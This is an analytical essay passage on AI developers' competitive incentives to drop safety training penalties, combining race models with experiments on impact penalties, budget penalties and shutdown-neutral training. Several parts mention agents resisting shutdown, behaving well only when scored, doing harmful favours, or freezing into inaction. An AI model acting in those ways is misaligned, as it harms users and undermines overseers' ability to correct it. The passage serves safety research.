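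With *n* equal developers, a developer that keeps its penalty along with all the others loses with probability (*n* − 1)/*n* instead of ½, and the condition becomes

*p* ≥ [η(*n* − 1)/*n*](1 − e^(−*m*κ))

For five developers at κ = 0.05, the threshold is about 16.6%. Each of the five would win only a fifth of the time anyway, so it has fewer wins to risk, and a larger share of its wins after dropping the penalty would otherwise have gone to its rivals. Each additional developer changes the threshold less, and it stays below 20.8%, about twice its value for two developers, however many there are.

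### Where either outcome can last

Developers who have already dropped a penalty face a different calculation from those who still have it. If both have dropped it, A expects (1 − *p*)(1 − η/2). If A restores the penalty alone, it expects (1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − η). A therefore has no reason to restore it as long as

*p* ≤ *T*/(1 + *T*), where *T* = (η/2)(e^(*m*κ) − 1)

At κ = 0.05, this limit is about 12.3%. Below 10.4%, both developers drop the penalty, and above 12.3% both keep it. Between the two values, either outcome can persist.

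The gap arises because a developer prevents less harm by keeping its penalty when its rival has dropped its own. If B keeps its penalty, A removes the risk from 57.4% of races by keeping its own, because A would have won those races with a risky system if it had dropped the penalty. If B has dropped its penalty, A makes only 42.6% of races safe by keeping its own, because B wins the rest with a risky system.

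The gap widens quickly as the penalty reduces capability more, so a penalty that reduces it a lot is much easier to keep than to restore. At κ = 0.20, the gap runs from 28% to 48%. If *p* is 40%, two developers who have always used the penalty have no reason to drop it, but two who have dropped it have no reason to restore it, even though the danger is the same.

Inside the gap, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At κ = 0.05 and *p* = 11%, A should keep the penalty only if it is at least 63% confident that B will. At *p* = 12%, it needs only about 13% confidence. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or drop the penalty should keep its own if *p* is above about 11.2%. The payoff differences are small, however. At *p* = 11%, dropping the penalty against a rival that keeps it lowers A's expected payoff from 0.600 to 0.596, so a modest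 change in either developer's circumstances could change which choice is better.

Several published models have a similar region. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls it the world of "Trust", in which both countries would rather pause together than race together but each fears pausing alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of why one firm can't escape a race by slowing down first. The leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

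The width of the region depends on who can cause the disaster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each develop at a baseline or an accelerated pace. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and if either country accelerates, both suffer harm *c*. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than ½. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, it is stable for both to stay at the baseline. It is also stable for both to accelerate, however large *c* is, because once one country has accelerated, the other can't avoid any of the harm by holding back.

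In the keep-or-drop game, by contrast, a developer that keeps its penalty prevents a disaster in the races it wins, so a high enough *p* makes keeping the better choice whatever the rival does. The model of Abraham and colleagues fits better where one careless developer can cause the disaster even if it loses, as might happen when several companies' agents are in wide use. In that case, penalties would be even harder to restore.

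In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) calculate when safe and unsafe development are stable in a game where the harm falls only on the unsafe developer. Two players develop safely or unsafely over an average of nine rounds, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. The player who gets further wins a prize of 100, split equally in a tie, but an unsafe winner may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. If players must choose one course for the whole game, only unsafe play is stable when the maximum setback risk is below 51.5%. Both are stable between 51.5% and 92.1%, and only safe play is stable above 92.1%.

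These thresholds are much higher than 10.4% because an unsafe player is certain to beat a safe one. The keep-or-drop game gives a similar lower threshold, 50%, when the race is extremely decisive and enmity is 1. The lower threshold depends little on whether the harm is private, because a developer deciding whether to be the only one to drop a penalty counts only its own losses in either game.

### When developers misjudge the danger

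Developers act on their estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Suppose κ is 0.05 and the true *p* is 15%, high enough that well-informed developers would keep the penalty. If both developers believe *p* is 8%, both drop the penalty, and the chance of disaster is 15%. If only A makes this mistake, B still does better by keeping its penalty. A then wins 57.4% of the time, so the chance of disaster is 8.6%.

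Inside the gap, one developer's overconfidence does more damage because it can lead both developers to drop their penalties, just as if both were overconfident. If the true *p* is 11% and A believes it is 8%, A drops its penalty. B knows the true figure and would have kept its penalty if A had kept its own, but since A drops its penalty, B does better to drop its own too.

Experts disagree too much about the risk to settle which side of the thresholds AI developers are on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites median forecasts of around 5% for human extinction and an earlier survey estimate of 31% for a bad or extremely bad outcome. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes of that severity. These figures all concern advanced AI as a whole. A single restraint penalty would prevent only part of that risk, perhaps a small part, so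 even someone who accepts the higher estimates could reasonably put *p* for a particular penalty below 10.4%.

Correcting mistakes about *p* would not always help. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that competition changes the strategic value of taking a risk even for people who judge it correctly. In the keep-or-drop game, two developers who know that *p* is 8% still drop a penalty with κ = 0.05.

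Greater fear of a disaster can make developers more willing to drop a penalty if they mainly fear each other's systems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, it becomes more willing to move first the worse it thinks ruin would be. In the keep-or-drop game, this distrust has the same effect as enmity. Suppose enmity, η, is 0.2, but A thinks B's system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster even with the penalty in place. B's victory is then worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, to A, as if η were 0.44. The threshold at κ = 0.05 rises from 2.6% to 5.7%, so A will drop some penalties it would otherwise have kept, to stop B from winning.

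### Dropping penalties one at a time

When an agent has several restraint penalties, the threshold for the set is lower than the sum of the individual thresholds. Suppose there are four penalties, each with κ = 0.05 and each preventing a separate 9% chance of disaster. Dropping all four would gain a developer 0.20 in performance and create a 31% chance of disaster. That is above the 28% threshold for the set, so the set is worth keeping if the rival keeps it too. But the 9% risk from dropping one penalty is below the 10.4% threshold for a single penalty, so a developer that can choose among them will drop one.

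With η = 0.8 and *m* = 6, A expects 0.600 if both developers keep all four penalties. If only A drops penalties, it expects 0.608 from dropping one, 0.606 from dropping two and 0.573 from dropping all four. If its rival never responded, A would drop only one penalty, because each further gain in performance adds less to its chance of winning while it has more wins to put at risk.

Once A has dropped a penalty, however, B does better to drop one too, which makes them level again. A then faces the same choice as at the start. The risk they have already taken lowers every payoff in the same proportion, so the added risk needed to deter dropping the next penalty is still 10.4%, and 9% is still too low. If each developer keeps matching the other, all four penalties go. Neither has gained an advantage, the chance of disaster is 31%, and each has an expected payoff of 0.41 instead of 0.60. Neither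 can then gain by restoring one penalty, or even all four, on its own.

Whether developers keep any penalties can therefore depend on whether they evaluate them as a package. If a company decides before each training run whether each individual penalty is worth the loss in performance, it could end up with none even if every decision is correct.

Penalties that back each other up are vulnerable for another reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety survives if some of them fail. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a one in ten billion chance, provided they fail independently and a disaster requires all of them to fail.

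Each backup penalty appears to add almost no protection while the others are in place. Suppose a disaster is certain unless at least one of three penalties works, and each fails independently 10% of the time. With all three, the chance of disaster is 0.1%. Dropping one raises it to 1%, dropping another raises it to 10%, and dropping the last makes disaster certain. At κ = 0.05 for each penalty, competing developers would drop two and keep the last, because only the last prevents more risk than the threshold requires. This would raise the chance of disaster a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%.

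Real penalties probably combine the two cases. An impact penalty and interruption rehearsal deal with partly different dangers, but an agent that stops on command also does less damage through its other faults. Penalties that rely on the same training method might fail together, for example if an agent learned to behave well only when it detected that someone was scoring it. A backup would then protect less than calculated, so dropping it would do less harm.

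### What the game leaves out

Real developers are rarely equal. If one is ahead, the ½ in the keeping condition becomes that developer's own chance of losing when both keep the penalty:

*p* ≥ η × (chance of losing) × (1 − e^(−*m*κ))

With *m* = 6, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 77% chance of winning. At η = 0.8 and κ = 0.05, the leader's threshold falls to 4.8% and its rival's rises to 15.9%. If *p* is 10%, the leader keeps its penalty whatever the rival does, and the rival drops its penalty. The chance of disaster is then 2.9%, compared with 10% for two equal developers, who would both drop the penalty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this "Subversion". The front-runner pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

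Developers can also lower a penalty's weight without removing it, which makes full restraint harder to sustain. If protection falls in proportion to the weight, keeping the whole penalty is stable only when *p* is at least η*m*κ/2. This threshold is 12% at κ = 0.05 and 48% at κ = 0.20, compared with 10.4% and 28% when the choice is all or nothing. At κ = 0.20 and *p* = 30%, a developer would lose by dropping the penalty but gain by cutting a quarter of it.

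Fernández Domingos and Han find an extreme case of this. When players can respond to each other, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they study. An opponent can play unsafe once, copy the other player's safe moves from then on, and win by half a step at almost no risk. Small cuts are less tempting when protection drops sharply below a certain penalty weight, as in the example of the deleted directory, because the developer takes on most of the danger for a fraction of the gain.

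The developers in the game also choose once, knowing every number in it. Real developers learn about their agents' faults from incidents, copy competitors that do well, and compete again with the next model, when they can respond to a rival's earlier choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to imitate the more successful ones. In a short race where an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast, developers would be better off if they all developed safely once the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But safe development spreads by imitation only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between these two thresholds, imitation spreads unsafe development instead.

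Below 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone in that model because it brings the benefits of the technology sooner. The keep-or-drop game leaves out this benefit and counts only who wins and whether a disaster follows, so both developers are better off keeping the penalty at any *p* above zero. Perhaps developers ought to drop a penalty that prevents very little harm but makes agents noticeably less useful, with or without a race. The game also leaves out customers who might prefer the safer agent, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of keeping a penalty and could even turn it into an advantage.

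## What the penalties have been measured to cost

In the keep-or-drop game, even a small capability cost, κ, can be enough to make developers drop a penalty. Published experiments don't measure κ as the game does, by its effect on the chance of winning. Most of them compare how many tasks an agent completes with and without a penalty. That comparison captures the benchmark loss, but a race also responds to time. A penalty can make training longer, and engineers need time to write and test the rules that detect violations. A rough way to add these up, offered here as an illustration, is

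κ = benchmark loss + (performance gained per week × weeks of delay)

A penalty that doesn't lower benchmark scores can still delay a developer. Suppose it adds one week to a ten-week training run and takes two weeks to write and test. If the developer's performance normally rises by 0.01 a week, this three-week delay makes κ 0.03. At the enmity and decisiveness used earlier (0.8 and 6), developers would drop the penalty unless it prevented at least a 6.6% chance of disaster. Extra computing that a developer buys costs money instead of time, and matters to the race if that money would otherwise have improved the agent.

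### Impact penalties

Li and Shi keep their penalty separate from the outcome reward, which applies to the whole attempt as usual. A rule-checking program examines every action, lowering the score of any that breaks a rule and raising the score of any that meets a requirement, such as reading a file before changing it. The training program scales the two kinds of score separately before combining them, so that rare violations still count. In the earlier example of the wiped directory, the agent would lose reward for the deletion instead of for all hundred commands.

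Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on Terminal-Bench five times with the penalty and five times without it. The penalised agents took far fewer harmful actions. They had not become passive, since they issued about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with 4 for the unpenalised agents. They completed 9.7% of tasks, and the unpenalised agents completed 12.2%. Li and Shi treat these success rates as statistically equal, but the runs varied so much that a large difference could have gone unnoticed. A 95% confidence interval for the penalty's effect on the success rate, calculated from their figures, runs from a gain of about 7 percentage points to a loss of about 12. A loss of 12 points would leave the agent completing almost nothing.

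Their results on airline customer service suggest that penalties can reduce performance. Without penalties, the same model's average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 over 20 rounds of training. With rules taken from the airline's policy, such as never modifying a basic-economy booking, it rose from 0.10 to only 0.35. However, the best rounds with the rules came close to the best without them, and these scores come from training rather than a separate test. Li and Shi's explanation is that the rules specify which changes are allowed, while the hard part of the task is working out which allowed change the customer wants.

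A badly designed penalty can make an agent useless by teaching it to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems using only a penalty for failed proof steps, with no reward for completing a proof. In all three runs its success rate fell to about zero, because an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. Adding credit for progress rescued only one run in three. Agents that are rewarded for success can also fall into this trap. In the airline tasks, general rules about checking before acting led the agent to stop making any risky calls, including the ones it needed. When every attempt at a hard task fails, they all get the same outcome reward, so only the penalty is left to guide training.

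Besides the credits and demonstrations described earlier, Li and Shi's remedy keeps the outcome reward and penalises specific forbidden actions rather than lack of progress. A developer that skipped these steps might see its agent collapse and conclude that the penalty harmed performance too much to keep, when a better version would have done little harm.

How much a penalty reduces task success also depends on how accurately the developer can detect violations. In a customer-service task, Li and Shi compared a fixed rule with a model that judged its own actions. The self-judging model caught every violation, and only about 6% of the violations it reported were false alarms. Yet agents trained on its judgments completed no tasks and still averaged 0.94 violations per episode. With the fixed rule, violations fell to 0.38 per episode and average success was 33%, though the three runs varied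 widely. A rule against every change that a task did not require is much harder to write than a rule against wiping a directory, so a broad impact penalty could reduce task success far more than the narrow ones in these experiments.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty on a much stronger model, GPT-6-Luna. Two agents share a code repository, and each has its own task. One agent needs a change to a file that the other owns, and the reviewer who should approve such changes is unavailable. The owner can make the change as a favour. The obvious way to do so breaks software belonging to an absent team, but there is always a harmless way.

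The agents normally earn 10 points for each test their work passes. Under the penalty, both also lose 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that fails. Choudhury and colleagues wrote this rule into the prompt and showed the agents a running record of their losses, but did not train the model on it. They also tried dropping the penalty and giving the agents reports on the harm their last task had caused. Each condition covered 20 runs of ten tasks. The last column is calculated from their figures.

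| Condition | Requester completed its task | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmless favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or reports | 77.5% | 43.9% | 43% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 54% |
| Report naming the files at fault | 83.0% | 25.5% | 61% |
| Report naming the exact change at fault | 83.5% | 20.7% | 69% |

The penalty lowers the score by 7 points on a benchmark that counts completed tasks, but raises it by about 10 points if only harmless favours count. The same penalty can therefore have a positive or negative κ, depending on what customers and leaderboards reward.

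Some of the loss was unnecessary. In one task, the owner made a harmless change to a log setting without the penalty, but with it only endorsed the proposal and left the work undone. In other tasks, the penalised agents found a better solution, such as adding an optional setting that left everyone else's software unchanged. The reports led to less harm and more completed tasks than the penalty did, except that the less detailed report led to slightly more harm. Some of the penalty's benefit may have come from information, since the penalised agents were also repeatedly told about the harm they caused. Because the model only read about the penalty, the experiment gives little idea of how much useful work would be lost by training with one.

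OpenAI's training of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 against destructive actions, described earlier, is a case closer to a frontier product. The flagship version of GPT-5.6 matched its predecessor on finishing tasks without overwriting data, which is compatible with a small κ. But the scores can't establish that κ is small, because successive models differ in much more than this part of their training. Measuring κ properly would require two versions of the same model, one trained with the reward for avoiding destructive actions and one without it.

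### Budget penalties

A penalty on wasted steps can make an agent more successful. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, the agent loses one fortieth of the reward for success whenever an action produces an observation it has already seen, such as a repeated error message. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with a limit of 50 steps each. After 100 rounds of training, the penalised agent completed 57.8% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 39.1% without the penalty. In unfamiliar rooms, the figures were 52.3% and 34.4%.

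In one logged game, both agents had to cool a mug. The agent trained without the penalty picked up the mug, then repeated a command to go where it already was until it ran out of steps. The penalised agent went to the fridge and finished in eight steps.

This is a large negative κ, but it comes from one training run per setting, so it may not replicate. Li and Shi saw a 2.4-fold speed-up from a different addition to the reward in a single run, but the effect changed sign when they repeated the run with identical settings. The ALFWorld comparison also stopped after a third of the full training schedule, so the penalty may have helped the agent learn sooner without improving its final performance, though faster learning would still help a developer in a race.

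Penalizing every step is different, because it penalizes useful steps as much as wasted ones. When Li and Shi added such a penalty to a chain of file-handling tasks, it made the results worse. They regard it as useful only for very long tasks. Whether a budget penalty lowers performance therefore depends on how much effort the agent was already wasting, and strong agents probably waste less than the small model in ALFWorld.

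A developer can also penalise long attempts without adding a term to the reward, by discounting rewards that arrive later. With a discount factor of γ (gamma), a reward that arrives *k* turns from now counts as γ*ᵏ* of its full value. At γ = 0.95, a success 20 turns away is worth 36% of an immediate one, and a success 40 turns away is worth 13%. *ProCredit* (2026) describes this as a length tax and reports that it shortened agents' attempts at all three levels of task difficulty. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all programs for training language models set γ to 1, which removes the penalty. A developer that set γ lower would be adding a restraint that most of its rivals don't use.

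Hard limits can reduce side effects as well as expense. Choudhury and colleagues cut the number of turns that the file's owner could take on each task. Owners did favours in 86% of tasks with 15 turns, 43% with eight, and none with four, when they still completed 98% of their own tasks. When an added instruction told them to help if they could, owners with four turns did favours in 87% of tasks. This shows that they had been able to do favours within the limit but had chosen not to. The limit did the developer little harm if customers cared only about the owner's task, but a lot if they cared about the requester's.

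### A reward for not minding interruption

The closest evidence on interruption rehearsal comes from a different method. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to train agents to be neutral about how long they run, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown, rather than penalising them for resisting.

Their reward, DReST, builds on an earlier paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. In that paper, the agent plays a series of short episodes and earns a preliminary reward in each for doing its task well. The training program then reduces that reward if the agent has already chosen the same running time often in the series. In a simplified version with a 10% reduction for each repetition, an agent that chose the long version three times in a row would get 100%, 90% and 81% of its preliminary reward. The agent earns the most reward by varying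 how long it runs and performing well at every length.

Cullen and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. By their measure of usefulness, agents trained with DReST scored 11% higher than conventionally trained ones with one learning algorithm and 18% higher with another. They also fine-tuned language models, which reached the maximum usefulness score and came close to full neutrality. A post also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a further test in which the language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

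These usefulness scores suggest a negative κ, but Thorstad points out that they leave out the main cost. The measure compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in the time it ran:

usefulness = average of (coins collected ÷ most coins possible in that running time)

Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short episode, or press the button and collect ten in a long one. An agent that always extends the episode collects ten. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 5.5. Both have a usefulness of 1 because they do as well as possible in the time they have, but the neutral agent collects 45% fewer coins on average. As the number of coins in the long episode grows, the loss approaches 50%. Thorstad considers this a large loss to accept for a safety measure he doubts is necessary. Cullen and colleagues accept that their usefulness metric differs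 from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

How much this would hurt a commercial agent depends on who decides when it stops. An agent that is neutral about running time loses nothing if the operator fixes that time. It does lose something if it can choose, for example, between handing in half-finished work and asking for another hour. A customer would want it to ask whenever the extra hour was worth the money, but a neutral agent might ask in only half of those cases.

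Interruption rehearsal need not have this drawback, because it penalises only resistance to a stop request, but it does add training time. If a developer adds one rehearsal for every nine ordinary attempts and interrupts each rehearsal halfway, training grows by about 5.6%, or roughly four days in a ten-week run. At 0.01 of performance a week, that is a κ of about 0.006. This guess covers only the added training time, and any benchmark loss from teaching agents to stop would add to it.

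### Training time and delay

Detecting violations can slow training. In Li and Shi's theorem-proving experiments, the model produced each step in milliseconds and then waited seconds for a program on ordinary processors to check it, so the expensive AI chips were busy less than 10% of the time. A developer can avoid much of this delay by running more checkers at once, at a modest extra expense. Coding agents already wait for programs to compile and tests to run, and a rule that inspects a command before it executes may add very little to that wait.

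Penalties can also make training faster. When every attempt in a group fails, a reward based only on the outcome is the same for all of them, so the agent learns nothing from them. On the chain of file-handling tasks, this wasted 65% of training rounds. With penalties for breaking rules and credits for meeting requirements, only 8% were wasted. A rival method that discards such groups and samples new ones still wasted 54% of its rounds and generated 5.6 times as many attempts as it used. When Li and Shi removed the credits, more rounds were wasted and the agent's final success was lower, so a penalty alone would save less time.

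The rules were written by hand, which would be slow for an agent with hundreds of tools. But on the file-handling tasks, three general rules based on labels for what each tool does, combined with the system's existing error codes, worked almost as well. If that held for commercial tools, most of the delay would fall on the first model a developer trained this way, because later models could reuse the rules. Penalties that need human judgment would still cause delay with every new product.

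### When the effects outlast the penalty

An agent may not change at once when its developer drops a safety penalty. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first to be safe and then to be helpful. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which one language model simulates the agent's tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Plaut trained the models on pairs of attempts in which one had scored higher than the other, rather than with a penalty in a reward. On average, 84% of the safety gained in the first stage remained after the second, measured against models trained only to be helpful.

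The capability cost survived too. At the stronger of Plaut's two training settings, averaging across models and evaluators gives these scores:

| Stage | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| After safety training | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| After later helpfulness training | 2.24 | 1.62 |

Safety training reduced the models' helpfulness by a third, and training them to be helpful afterward restored less than a fifth of the loss. If restraint penalties behave the same way, a developer that drops one while continuing to train the same model will gain little performance at first, which makes dropping it for a quick advantage less tempting. The developer will also see little extra harm at first, and may wrongly conclude that the penalty wasn't preventing any. The full effects might appear only in a new model trained without the penalty, and by then rivals might have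 dropped theirs too.

A simpler explanation for Plaut's result is that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. Plaut doubts this but hasn't ruled it out. The scores partly support it, since models that received only helpfulness training ended with an average helpfulness of 2.21, no better than the 2.22 they started with. Earlier studies found that further training, sometimes on harmless data, easily eroded chatbots' refusals of harmful requests. A leading developer's reinforcement learning is far more intensive than Plaut's second stage, so it could remove the protection, and the loss of helpfulness that came with it, much sooner.

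The trade-off in these models isn't inevitable either. Across all of Plaut's training schemes, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness, even when the training rewarded both. But GPT-5.1, which Plaut tested without further training, averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.35 for safety. An agent that looks up the missing information before acting can get full marks for both. The small models mostly learned to stop and ask the user instead, which is safe but leaves the task unfinished.

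### From short tasks to day-long ones

Most of these experiments trained models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters on tasks of a few dozen steps. Frontier agents are far more capable and can work for a day or more, and one of these differences may raise κ while the other lowers it.

A narrow impact penalty should hinder a more capable agent less, because a strong agent can more often find a harmless way to finish. Without any penalty, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in at most 1.4% of the favours that Choudhury and colleagues had designed to tempt agents into harm, compared with up to 49.7% for GPT-6-Luna. But Sonnet also did favours in only about 29% of tasks, compared with about 70% for GPT-6-Luna, so it's unclear how much of its lower rate of harm came from skill and how much from doing fewer favours. A stronger model also wastes fewer steps, so a budget penalty can improve it less.

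Errors in the penalty add up over longer tasks. If a checker wrongly flags one acceptable action in a thousand, an agent that takes 50 actions will receive at least one undeserved penalty in about 5% of attempts, and an agent that takes 2,000 will receive at least one in 86%. Small deliberate penalties also add up. The fully trained ALFWorld agent still repeated an observation in about 9% of its steps. At that rate, an agent on a 2,000-step task would lose about 4.5 units of reward for repetition and gain only 1 for success, so it would do better to give up at the start. The developer would have to shrink the penalty as tasks grew longer. Discounting has the same problem. At γ = 0.95, a success 1,000 turns away is worth practically nothing, and even at γ = 0.999 it is worth only 37% of its full value.

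On this evidence, a precise rule against a few destructive commands probably has little downside for a frontier developer, and a penalty on obvious waste may have none. The experiments don't support even a rough estimate of the downside of broad impact penalties or of interruption rehearsal on long tasks.

Even with better experiments, developers would struggle to measure the small performance losses that matter in a close race. To detect a one-percentage-point difference around a 50% success rate with the usual statistical confidence, a developer would need about 39,000 independent attempts with each version of the agent, and more if results varied between training runs. This is feasible for tasks that take minutes, but tasks that take a day would require more than a century of running time for each version, spread across however many copies the developer could afford to run.

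## When cheaper safety does not make the race safer

If even a small loss of capability can lead developers to drop a penalty, an obvious remedy is research that reduces that loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives the usual reasoning that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and has little effect on general capabilities. This remedy always works in the keep-or-drop game. With enmity of 0.8 and decisiveness of 6, halving κ from 0.05 to 0.025 lowers the threshold from 10.4% to 5.6%, so developers would keep some penalties they would otherwise drop.

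But developers in that game choose only whether to keep the penalty. Real developers also decide how capable an agent to release, how long to let it work unattended and how many copies to run. A better penalty may lead them to take more risk in those decisions.

### Spending a safety advance on performance

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) imagine that researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and that every company learns the method. They ask how the systems in use several years later could still be as risky as before.

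In their model, each developer chooses a point on a curve showing the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, compares this to investing, where higher returns come with higher risk. A safety advance raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. The developer can stay at that performance and keep the extra safety, or move along the new curve to a more capable but riskier system. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation, and competition makes it more tempting.

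Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident if it works alone for an hour, and a 6% chance if it works alone for a day. A better impact penalty cuts both risks by two thirds. A developer that had accepted a 2% risk can now sell an agent that works alone for a day at the same risk. If its rivals do likewise, everyone's products improve but the risk of a serious accident stays at 2%.

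Developers can't keep turning safety advances into performance, because at some point more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Those that care little about safety may already be at this limit, in which case a safety advance reduces risk. More careful developers can still increase performance, so small safety advances may not improve total safety until they reach the limit. Safety research could therefore help most when developers are least careful.

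Modeling Cooperation notes that total risk can even rise in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that it considers highly unlikely to hold in practice. The model also leaves out safety research that pushes the performance boundary outward. Some restraint penalties might have this effect. For example, the penalty on repeated observations made a small agent more successful at household tasks.

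### Making the riskiest version safer

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that risk can rise in a model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state at level 1 or 2 can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2 it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is the paper's measure of enmity.

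In one example from Stafford and colleagues, *e* is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. The cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. They vary the risk of the most powerful version and find that the states change their behaviour at about 17% and 20%. The last column below is calculated from their settings.

| Risk of the most powerful version, per attempt | What the states do | Chance the race ends in disaster |
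|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, then use the cautious version if the laggard catches up | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader uses the cautious version and the laggard waits; both use the most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version | 17.1% |
| Just above 5% | Both always use the most powerful version | 5.3% |

Cutting the risk per attempt from 22% to 16% makes a disaster more than four times as likely, because both states start using a version they had been holding back. Even when the most powerful version is almost as safe as the cautious one, the race is more dangerous than at 22%. These figures apply if the states settle into the safest available equilibrium.

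Higher enmity never lowers the risk in this model, but it makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals deploy their most powerful versions anyway, so making those versions safer reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that when states are less hostile, researchers may sometimes do better to delay sharing their results until they can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also work on making a weaker version safer, so that states choose it over the powerful one.

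The most powerful version of an AI agent might work unattended for days with broad permissions, while the cautious version might ask a person before doing anything irreversible. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but OpenAI took a small step toward the more powerful version when it gave GPT-5.6 more autonomy by relying on training instead of warning prompts.

### A penalty that halves the risk

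A developer may compensate for a safety advance even without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation*, a blog post, models a single developer that chooses how much AI to deploy:

expected value = e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

Here *C* is the amount deployed, measured by its value to the developer, and *k* is how much the developer prefers going without the AI to a disaster. The first factor is the chance of avoiding a disaster, which rises with *S*, the amount of safety work. The developer's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is less than *k*.

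Suppose *C* counts contracts for an office agent, each worth 1 unit to the developer, and *k* is 100. With the existing impact penalty, each contract has about a 1 in 150 chance of causing a disaster, so *S* is 150. The developer stops at 50 contracts, because it then has 150 units to lose, and one more contract would add 1 unit but put those 150 at a 1 in 150 risk, an expected loss of 1 unit. The total chance of disaster across the 50 contracts is about 28%.

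A better impact penalty then halves the risk per contract to 1 in 300. If the developer kept to 50 contracts, the chance of disaster would fall to 15%. But each further contract is now worth signing until the developer has 300 units to lose, so it signs 200, and the chance of disaster rises to 49%.

The choice makes sense for the developer, because its expected value rises from 107 units to 154, compared with 127 if it had stayed at 50 contracts. But other people would also face the higher risk, and they might get little of the gain. The probabilities are far too high for an ordinary office agent, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. *C* could equally stand for autonomy, such as the number of hours an agent works unattended.

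The result depends on at least 200 contracts being available. If customers want only 75, the developer signs 75 and the chance of disaster falls from 28% to 22%. If they want 100, the chance stays at 28%, because the additional contracts exactly offset the lower risk of each. The post compares this to flying, where safer aircraft led to more crashes at first because hardly anyone would have flown in aircraft as dangerous as the earliest ones. Once flying was common, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, since airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

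### Cheaper computing and subsidies

A government or cloud company might try to make safety more affordable by lowering the price of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

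Safety is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β determine how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ determines how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and safety starts at 9, which gives a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. A fall in price then leads a developer to double the compute it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, the chance falls to 88.3%, because the extra performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety work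 increases it. Developers could prevent this fall by moving more of their compute to safety, but in equilibrium they don't move enough.

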